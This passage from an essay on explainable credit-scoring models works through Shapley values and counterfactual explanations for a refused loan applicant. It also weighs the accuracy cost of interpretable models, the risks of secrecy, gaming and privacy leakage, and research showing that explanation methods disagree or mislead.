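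Suppose the bank's reference applicant earns 50,000 euros, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for five years. That person's z is 1.0 and the woman's is −1.5, so there is a gap of −2.5 to share out. The program starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the woman's values one at a time, noting how far each swap moves the score. The size of a move may depend on which values the program has already swapped, so it averages over every possible order. For n features, the share of feature i is

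φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the woman's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For a linear model the order makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the two applicants:

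| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Calculation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −0.9 × (2 − 0) | −1.8 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | 0.1 × (3 − 5) | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | −2.5 |

The bank could tell her that missed payments account for 72% of the difference, income for 20% and her short time at the address for 8%.

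The averaging matters when features interact. If the model also subtracted 0.6 for anyone who has both missed a payment and moved within the past four years, the deduction would apply when the program swapped in the second of those two values. Each value comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned 0.3 of the deduction on average. The share for missed payments becomes −2.1 and the share for years at the address becomes −0.5.

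Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions account exactly for the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the bank changes the model so that the feature counts for more in every combination. LIME also adds up contributions, but its usual settings don't guarantee all three. Calculating exact Shapley values takes far more computation as features are added, because three features form eight sets but 20 form over a million. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of sets. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators is in effect LIME with weights derived from the theory of Shapley values.

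The proof doesn't specify whom to compare her with. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction, but a bank could defend other choices. If the reference were someone with 35,000 euros, one missed payment and three years at the address, her shares would be +0.25 for income, −0.9 for missed payments and 0 for the address. Her income would then count in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. An applicant who receives only percentages can't tell that the bank chose a reference, so the bank should name it in the letter.

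### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turn the training procedure round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the application until the model gives the desired result, while keeping the changes small. The program looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance from her real application. The program raises λ step by step, giving more weight to the gap between f(x′) and y′, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Restarting from different random points can find other solutions.

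The choice of distance largely determines the advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on feature k. Dividing by it makes a change of 10,000 euros comparable with a change of three years. Adding up plain differences, instead of squaring them, favours solutions that change one or two features a lot over those that change everything a little, and so produces short explanations. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income, 1 for missed payments and 3 for years at the address. These are some of the changes that would have got the woman her loan:

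| Change | New z | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| One missed payment and an income of 52,000 euros | 0 | 2.2 |
| An income of 70,000 euros | 0 | 3.0 |
| 18 years at her address | 0 | 5.0 |

The nearest approval is the one with no missed payments. One missed payment instead of two would not have been enough, since z would still be −0.6. But if incomes varied twice as much, with a MAD of 20, the income of 70,000 euros would have a distance of only 1.5 and would become the official reason. A more awkward problem arises if over half of the applicants have never missed a payment, because the MAD for missed payments is then zero and the bank has to make up a scale.

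Without constraints, the search would also propose a third of a missed payment, since that is just enough to reach the cut-off. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had the same problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simpler distance measure, the program proposed values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race to those two values, the program proposed grade averages as high as 8.4 for students who had about 3. The distance measure based on the MAD gave sensible answers, which changed only exam scores and race.

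For both black students in the example, the counterfactual included being white. Counterfactuals can therefore reveal that a decision depends on race, but they can't show that it doesn't, because a counterfactual may leave out factors that mattered.

Different counterfactuals let the applicant do different things. She can't undo the missed payments, but she can check whether they happened. She can aim for an income of 70,000 euros, though that isn't very realistic. Even reaching it might not get her the loan, because the method assumes that everything else stays the same. If she moved to another city for the better salary, her years at her address would drop to zero, z would be −0.3, and the bank would refuse her again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept this simplification because a model of how people's circumstances affect one another would be hard to build and to explain. They recommend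 giving people several counterfactuals instead of one.

### Matching the outputs to the law

Each method gives the applicant something different, and the laws described earlier use different words for what she should get:

| Output | What it tells her | Legal phrase it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard: "You have 10 points and needed 40" | How the bank scores everyone, and how it arrived at her result | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" (GDPR, Articles 13 to 15) |
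| Rule list: "We refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" | The rule that decided her case | "The reasons" for the decision (Quebec) |
| LIME: "For people like you, missed payments lower the score most" | Roughly how the model behaves near her | "Interpret a system's output" (AI Act, Article 13), for the loan officer |
| Shapley values: "Missed payments account for 72% of the difference" | How she compares with a reference the bank chose | "Principal factors" (Quebec), or the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) |
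| Counterfactual: "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" | One change that would have been enough | The right to "contest the decision" (GDPR, Article 22(3)) |

These matches between methods and legal requirements are matters of judgement, and no court has ruled on most of them. The match for counterfactuals is the safest, because the Court of Justice itself suggested that kind of explanation. LIME's linear model only approximates the random forest, so it fits poorly with the Court's words "actually applied", and Shapley values compare the applicant with somebody who may not exist. A careful bank could send her Shapley values and two or three counterfactuals together, so that she learns both what counted against her and what would have been enough to get the loan.

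She may still have a question that the letter doesn't answer. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, argue that researchers have confused making a system explainable with explaining it to someone. They compare a fixed explanation to a bank's security camera footage. An investigator may have hundreds of hours of footage but need only three seconds of it, and nobody can know in advance which seconds those will be. They would therefore let people explore the available information for their own purposes.

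Suppose the woman finds that one of the two missed payments was the bank's error, and wants to know whether correcting it would get her the loan. With the scorecard, she can add 18 points to her 10 and see that she is still short of 40. With the rule list, she can see that the first rule no longer applies to her, that she earns more than 35,000 euros, and that the bank should have approved her. With only a list of percentages or a single counterfactual, she has to write to the bank again.

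## Measured costs: accuracy, secrecy and leaked data

A legal requirement for readable models could leave applicants worse off. Suppose a bank replaces its neural network with a rule list that misjudges one more applicant in every hundred. The bank can now explain every refusal clearly, but if 50,000 people apply each year, it makes 500 extra mistakes. It turns away some people who would have repaid, lends to others who then default, and charges borrowers a little more interest to cover its losses. In a hospital, extra mistakes might kill patients.

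Credit researchers often describe a trade-off between interpretability and performance. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) presents lenders' choice this way, because logistic regression is easy to interpret but may predict less well than ensembles of trees. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that there is "of course" a trade-off between a model's interpretability and its representational capacity, meaning the range of patterns it can express. But greater capacity does not always make a model more accurate. A neural network can express a rule in which income matters only for people under 30 who have moved twice, but this helps the bank only if borrowers really behave that way and the records contain enough of them to show it. Otherwise the network may fit chance patterns in the records. How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model therefore has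 to be measured.

### Early evidence against the trade-off

Work on the pneumonia model described earlier began with a sacrifice of accuracy. In the 1990s, researchers predicting which pneumonia patients would die got the best results from a neural network, but they chose logistic regression for use with patients. A rule-learning program had concluded from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of death, and nobody could tell whether the network had learned the same thing. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used additive models with terms for pairs of features. These were about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, so doctors no longer had to give up accuracy to see the asthma rule. An accuracy test would not have exposed the rule, because patients with asthma did die less often in the records.

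COMPAS, the software that some American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Broward County data. Rudin also points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms for the rule list, which needs only three facts.

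This comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. That three rules matched a secret score is a good reason not to pay for the score, but a large ensemble of trees would have been harder to match.

The 2018 FICO Explainable Machine Learning Challenge comes closer to the bank's problem. The organisers told entrants to build a black-box model that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data. This is one dataset, and her team built the interpretable model, as it did in the COMPAS comparison.

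Rudin concludes that the trade-off is a myth for data with meaningful features, and that for high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She has several reasons besides accuracy:

- If an explanation reproduced a black box perfectly, one could use the explanation and throw the black box away. Explanations of black boxes must therefore be wrong in places.
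- Anyone who combines a score with outside knowledge needs to know what the score already includes. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.
- When a prediction goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.
- People who can read a model find mistakes in the data and correct them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

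Her argument about perfect explanations is narrower than she claims, because it applies to an explanation that imitates the whole model but not to a counterfactual, which can be exactly true. Her point about outside knowledge is stronger. A loan officer who hears that an applicant's employer is about to close can see from a scorecard that this information isn't among the model's inputs. With a neural network, the officer can't easily tell whether the applicant's postcode has already lowered the score for the same reason.

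### Why an accurate readable model often exists

It may seem odd that a handful of rules could ever match an ensemble of several hundred trees. Rudin's explanation is the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's error:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration and ε is the margin. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same crime.

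Suppose the bank tests its models on 10,000 past loans, and the best one misjudges 10% of them. Chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the bank has little reason to prefer this model to one that misjudges 10.5%. People also default because they fall ill or lose their jobs, which no application form can predict, and this limits how accurate any model can be. Many different formulas may come close to that limit. The more there are, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to read.

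The argument is about likelihood, since a large Rashomon set could still consist entirely of complicated models. Even if it contains a simple one, somebody has to find it. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. This makes the trade-off between accuracy and brevity explicit, but it also makes training a much harder search problem. CORELS found the best possible rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute, but Rudin accepts that larger problems are often difficult and that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build such models.

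A large Rashomon set also complicates the explanations. Two models can make the same number of errors but on different people. In the worked example, the rule list refuses an applicant with missed payments and a high salary, while the scorecard would approve her. If the two models were equally accurate, a full explanation of her refusal would have to mention that the bank had chosen the rule list.

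### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Larger comparisons now exist, mostly by people unconnected to the early cases. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes on 20 datasets in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025). They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records).

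These studies usually compare interpretable models with *boosted trees*, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for building them. Boosted trees long set the standard for tabular data, but *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that some deep learning models do as well or better, and so do *tabular foundation models* on small datasets. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, mostly synthetic. The bank gives such a model its past loans and the new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training.

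Three studies from 2026 show how much depends on the choice of readable model:

- Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, used 24 real datasets on subjects such as credit risk, marketing and health. The readable models included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which is an additive model with terms for pairs of features, and RuleFit, which takes if-then rules from an ensemble and adds them up with weights.
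- Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan-default records. In a further experiment on six of these, they varied the default rate.
- *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used OpenML-CC18, a standard collection of classification tasks.

All three measure accuracy by *AUC*. An AUC of 0.77 means that, 77% of the time, the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. One point in the table is 0.01 of AUC.

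| Benchmark | Readable model | Black-box model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy, 24 real datasets | EBM, 0.908 | LightGBM, 0.909 | 0.1 |
| Same | RuleFit, 0.900 | LightGBM, 0.909 | 0.9 |
| Baesens and colleagues, six datasets, 15% default rate | Logistic regression, 0.716 | CatBoost, 0.770 | 5.4 |
| Same | Logistic regression, 0.716 | TabPFN-3, 0.783 | 6.7 |
| *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* | Single decision tree, 0.714 | Random forest, 0.851 | 13.7 |
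| Same | Single decision tree, 0.714 | TabPFN v2, 0.872 | 15.8 |

A single decision tree, the textbook example of an interpretable model, performs badly. Logistic regression also loses some accuracy, although the result probably understates how well it can do. Baesens and colleagues prepared the data with the same automatic steps throughout and used default settings in this experiment, whereas credit analysts often group and transform features by hand before they fit a scorecard. Rudin's claim that simple models perform about as well as complex ones is about carefully prepared data. Logistic regression also compares better when data are scarce. With only 750 past loans, it was 0.4 points behind CatBoost, though still 2.7 behind TabPFN-3, and when only one loan in 400 defaulted, it did slightly better than CatBoost.

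EBM almost closes the gap, but it may be hard to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect and found an average of 2,278 table cells for EBM, 3,051 tree endings for LightGBM and 133 terms for RuleFit. He points out that these units aren't equivalent, but 2,278 cells are still a lot to inspect. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and surfaces in models like EBM are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know about the subject.

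This matters more to an auditor than to the woman who was refused a loan. She doesn't need to inspect the whole model, because an additive model shows exactly how much each feature contributed to her score, however many cells it has. By Krishnamoorthy's figures, a model whose individual decisions can be explained faithfully loses about a tenth of a point, while one that a person could check from end to end loses nearly a full point.

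Neither figure shows how much accuracy a bank would give up by choosing an interpretable model over the newest black boxes. Baesens and colleagues did not test additive or rule-based models, and none of these studies compares such a model with TabPFN-3 on loan data. Across all 14 datasets, TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 1.4 points. If an additive model matched boosted trees on those datasets, as EBM nearly did in Krishnamoorthy's tests, the bank would give up between one and two points. It would also avoid a fault that AUC doesn't measure. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 on average. A bank could correct for the underestimate only if it noticed it.

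Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets bear on Goodman and Flaxman's point about capacity. One contains a pattern that appears only when three features are considered together, so a model limited to pairs cannot represent it. Boosted trees have the capacity to represent it, but they and the other five methods in the study did little better than guessing. On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients, a compact model that Krishnamoorthy designed beat all the black boxes by half a point to a point.

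These benchmarks test models on records that resemble the training data. But real applicants change, and a bank may start lending in a region or to an age group it has never served. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, using an additive model that includes pairs of features. On 300 ordinary datasets, the model came 7th of 32 methods at classification and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities such as house prices. When they removed whole regions of the data from training and tested on those regions, the model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage is large, but two datasets account for more than half of it, and the researchers had searched for regions that are hard to predict. The result is encouraging for readable models, but it would be more convincing if repeated with a bank's own records from before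 and after a recession.

### Images, language and other raw data

The evidence so far concerns tables whose columns already mean something. A colour photograph of a million pixels contains three million numbers, and none of them means anything alone. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless even if accurate. Decision trees have the same difficulty because, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, each split considers only a single feature. In language, a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and no short rule list can match a language model at interpreting a covering letter.

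Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but she thinks designers can still build in some interpretability. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks the researchers derived it from. The comparisons are faithful explanations because the model uses them in its calculation. But the network also learned its own measure of similarity, and it gives users no explanation of why two throats count as alike.

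Lenders use raw data too. Baesens and colleagues report that deep learning has produced excellent results in credit with text, networks of connected borrowers, and data that changes over time. They also cite a foundation model that Revolut, a financial technology company, trained on banking transactions. A bank that used only a scorecard would lose much of what such data can add. Under privacy law, this loss matters less than it seems, because data minimisation already requires the bank to justify collecting records of a customer's every purchase for a loan decision.

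### A requirement that allows for the cost

Rudin's proposals avoid most of the accuracy objection. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would allow the black box but require the company to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under either rule, a hospital could keep a neural network that reads scans if no interpretable model performed as well.

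The main drawback would then be the extra labour. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models built to be sparse take significantly longer to train. Rudin considers the extra work small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health. That argument is harder to make when the decision concerns a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

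The rule would also depend on a fair comparison. A company that wanted to keep its black box could test it against a single decision tree and report a gap of 14 points. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods on their 79 classification datasets, so a regulator couldn't prevent this by naming one approved alternative. Companies would have to test several interpretable methods. Someone would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal performance, which amounts to choosing ε in the definition of the Rashomon set.

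### Trade secrets

Disclosure has its own costs, whichever model the bank uses. Rudin expects that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers turned to interpretable models, because customers would not pay repeatedly to use a model with only three rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. This might work for courts and hospitals, but it is hard to imagine for competing banks.

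However, a bank can use a readable model without publishing it. Its staff and the regulator could understand the scorecard without competitors ever seeing it. Under the GDPR, a regulator or court can weigh the bank's secret against an applicant's request. But simple models are easy to reconstruct. The logistic regression in the worked example consists of three weights and a starting value, so a competitor who obtained the exact scores of four suitably different applicants could calculate all four numbers.

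The formula may also be worth less than it used to be. Baesens and colleagues expect that if good foundation models become widely available, lenders will compete less on slightly better models and more on their data and how well they use the predictions. A lender could then explain its model and lose little, as long as it kept its data to itself.

Secrecy also harms the public. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air ideal for outdoor activities, when other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that outsiders will never find out what went wrong, because the model is proprietary.

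### Gaming

Companies also worry that applicants who know the rules will game them. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming a better credit risk. If the woman learns that missed payments count heavily and pays every bill on time for a year, her score rises and the bank gains a more reliable customer.

This reply works for missed payments but not for every feature. In the earlier German credit example, opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks in it would have changed the result. People with savings may well default less often, but moving 100 marks into a new account does not make an applicant more likely to repay. Once enough applicants do it, the account no longer predicts repayment, and the bank has to drop the feature. Disclosure can therefore reduce accuracy when a model uses features that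 predict repayment but do not influence it. Rudin would say that the bank should never have relied on them. That may be right, but then a bank that disclosed its model would lose some of the accuracy measured in benchmarks.

Gaming is a more serious problem when people are trying to evade detection, as in fraud, where publishing the rules would show criminals what to avoid. Most loan applicants can't do the same, because the bank gets their payment history from a credit bureau and they can't easily fake it. A black box gives little protection against gaming if the bank sends applicants counterfactual explanations, because each one describes a change that would have led to approval.

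### What explanations give away

Explanations can also let outsiders reconstruct the model. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues studied gradient-based explanations, a kind of feature attribution that gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. One such explanation reveals every weight of a linear model. For a neural network with one hidden layer, they proved that the number of explanations an outsider needs depends on the size of the network, not on the number of features. In their experiments, reconstructing a model took far fewer queries with gradients than with predictions alone.

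A refusal letter contains much less information than a gradient, and an applicant can't normally submit thousands of invented applications as a researcher can. But an online tool that shows people a new explanation each time they change their details would come close to allowing that experiment. The counterfactuals that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends would disclose less at a time.

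Explanations can leak information about people as well as models. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that gradient-based explanations help an outsider work out whose records were in the training data. Methods that probe the model with altered inputs, as LIME does, leaked less. Explanations that name the most influential training records leaked more than gradient-based ones, because an outsider could use them to recover a significant part of the dataset. Minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than the majority. If a bank trains its lending model on past borrowers, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour borrowed from the bank. If a model were trained only on patients with a certain disease, the same discovery would reveal a diagnosis.

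Interpretable models do not always protect personal data better. A list of three rules can hold few facts about individuals, and Rudin thinks privacy problems may be easier to detect in interpretable models. But some interpretable models explain a decision by citing past cases. Billa and colleagues include one such method, k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case according to the most similar old ones, and the bird network shows pieces of its training photographs. If those photographs were patients' scans, or the most similar case were a borrower the reader could identify, the explanation would itself disclose someone else's personal data.

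A right that privacy law gives to one person can therefore reduce other people's privacy. When a refused applicant asks for an explanation, the past borrowers whose records trained the model have no say. If minorities are the most exposed, some of the loss of privacy falls on the people whom explanations are often meant to protect from discrimination.

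## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Suppose the bank's neural network rejects the woman's application mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation method attributes the refusal to her two missed payments. The letter she gets is specific and easy to believe, so she pays every bill on time for a year, applies again and is refused again. She has also missed her chance to argue that the postcode stands in for ethnicity. If the bank had given her no explanation, she would at least have known that the reason was missing.

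Strictly speaking, the letter breaks the GDPR, since the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure the bank "actually applied". But neither she nor a regulator who reads only the letter can tell. If a bank can satisfy the law in practice with any plausible story, the law protects nobody. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make this objection to both European and American rules. They warn that governance could become a "box-ticking" exercise and say that new laws have already prompted companies to market "half-baked" explanation products. The strength of the objection depends on how often the explanation methods go wrong.

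### Several correct explanations of one refusal

An explanation can also mislead without being false. The three-feature formula from the worked example gives the woman a score of −1.5. Compared with a strong applicant, who earns 50,000 euros, has missed no payments and has spent five years at the same address, she falls short mostly because of her missed payments. Now compare her with a weak applicant, who earns 30,000 euros, has missed three payments and has spent three years at the same address. That person's score is −2 + 1.5 − 2.7 + 0.3 = −2.9, so the woman is ahead by 1.4, and the Shapley values change accordingly:

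| Feature | Share of the gap, compared with the strong applicant | Share of the gap, compared with the weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Missed payments | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Years at address | −0.2 | 0 |
| Total | −2.5 | +1.4 |

The same two missed payments now count in her favour. Both columns are correct, because her payment record is worse than the strong applicant's and better than the weak one's. A bank could defend comparing her with either applicant, since the strong one resembles a typical approval and the weak one a typical refusal.

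No bank would send her the right-hand column as its reasons for a refusal, because nothing in it counts against her. A subtler and more troubling choice is to compare her with someone the bank would approve, who earns 70,000 euros and otherwise matches her. Her income then accounts for the entire gap and her missed payments for none of it. A letter based on that comparison would be accurate, but it would give her no reason to check whether the bank had recorded the missed payments correctly.

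### How often explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who use explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

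The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the k most important features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

*Rank agreement* counts a feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Other measures also depend on whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

Two simple methods can rank the features differently even in the worked example. The gradient of a linear formula is its weights: 0.05 for income, −0.9 for missed payments and 0.1 for years at the address. By size, the order is missed payments, address, income. Another method multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value, which gives 2.0, −1.8 and 0.3 respectively, so the order is income, missed payments, address. Both lists contain the same three features, so feature agreement is perfect, but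 no feature holds the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero. Part of the difference comes from the unit used for income. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands of euros, its weight would be 0.5 and income would rank above the address in the first list.

Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features of defendants in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, and they disagreed about neural networks at least as much as about logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed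 closely about whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two gradient-based methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was. Nearly another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and the rest mostly concerned which methods suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation is most useful when the model has relied on something nobody expected. The finding that 86% had only arbitrary rules or no idea how to resolve disagreements comes from just 14 people.

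Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. The results support this reading. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, which divides up the output's difference from a reference, as SHAP does. But the methods that measure sensitivity disagreed with those that measure contributions. So the study is better evidence that the phrase "the reasons for the decision" is ambiguous than that the methods are broken. A data scientist can run several methods and learn what each one measures, but a refused applicant gets one letter and probably doesn't know whether the reasons in it describe sensitivity or contributions.

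*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. The bank's letters would then depend less on its choice of method, although two methods can agree and both mislead. The proposal also partly supports Goodman and Flaxman's position, because developers who want dependable explanations would have to plan for them before training.

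Retraining can change the explanations too, even if the explanation method stays the same. *Signal or noise* applied attribution methods to neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks learned the same task from the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. All performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52, and it was 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. Each attribution may describe its own network faithfully, but a bank that retrained its network could give the same applicant different reasons, even if her details, the training data and the accuracy stayed the same.

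### What an attribution leaves open

People usually want an attribution so that they can do something with it, such as work out whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether they can. They considered methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference data.
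- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get alone.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients.

In an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, the same attribution can fit curves on which a small change has opposite effects. Suppose the income curve has a height of 2.0 at the woman's 40,000 euros and 2.5 at the reference applicant's 50,000, so her income contributes −0.5. If the curve rises steadily between those points, a small pay rise would raise her score. But if it dips to 1.8 at 42,000 euros before climbing to 2.5, a rise of 2,000 euros would lower her score. The contribution is −0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the curve's heights at the two incomes.

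Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Take any attribution value and any behaviour of the model close to the applicant. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks normally are, it contains a model with both. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score. The rates of correct answers that she can count on, whichever model she faces, satisfy

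correct rate when the true answer is no ≤ 1 − correct rate when the true answer is yes

Tossing a coin gives 50% on both sides, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals. For 20 examples per network, they moved a feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on others, and on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers saw no way to tell whether a method would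 work for a given model without already knowing a lot about that model.

Shapley values still correctly divide up the gap from a reference. The error comes when the reader treats a negative share as advice, though an applicant who reads that income accounts for 20% of the difference could understandably conclude that she should earn more. The result does not apply to linear models, because anyone who knows the reference can work back from the share to the weight. In the worked example, dividing the share of −1.8 by two missed payments gives a weight of −0.9.

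Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose the question is whether a feature can change the output by at least ε when it moves by up to δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the feature. The tester tries n random changes. She never reports an effect that isn't there, and she detects a real one with probability

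1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 runs, which is still little work for a computer that scores loan applications.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a problem that running the model doesn't solve. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model needs the patient's age to subtract its normal effect from the reading, even though age alone reveals nothing about who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods can all present it as important. A common test of faithfulness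 is to remove the feature and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing age does lower accuracy, so an explanation that presents age as important passes the test.

In a sense the explanation should pass the test, because the model does use age. It misleads only someone who takes it as a fact about the disease. The Court of Justice requires the bank to explain its procedure, not the causes of default, so this problem affects what people can do with an explanation more than whether the explanation complies. But it matters a good deal in discrimination cases, because a regulator who finds age among the reasons may suspect that the model penalises older applicants, when it may be using age to cancel out age's influence on another feature.

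Haufe and colleagues point out that linear and additive models have the same weakness, so people can misread a scorecard in this way too. They want researchers to define what an explanation should establish before designing a method, and then to test the method on artificial data for which they know the right answer. Most of the laws described earlier don't help with the first step, because they require "meaningful information" or "principal factors" without specifying what the information should establish.

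### When the bank picks the explanation

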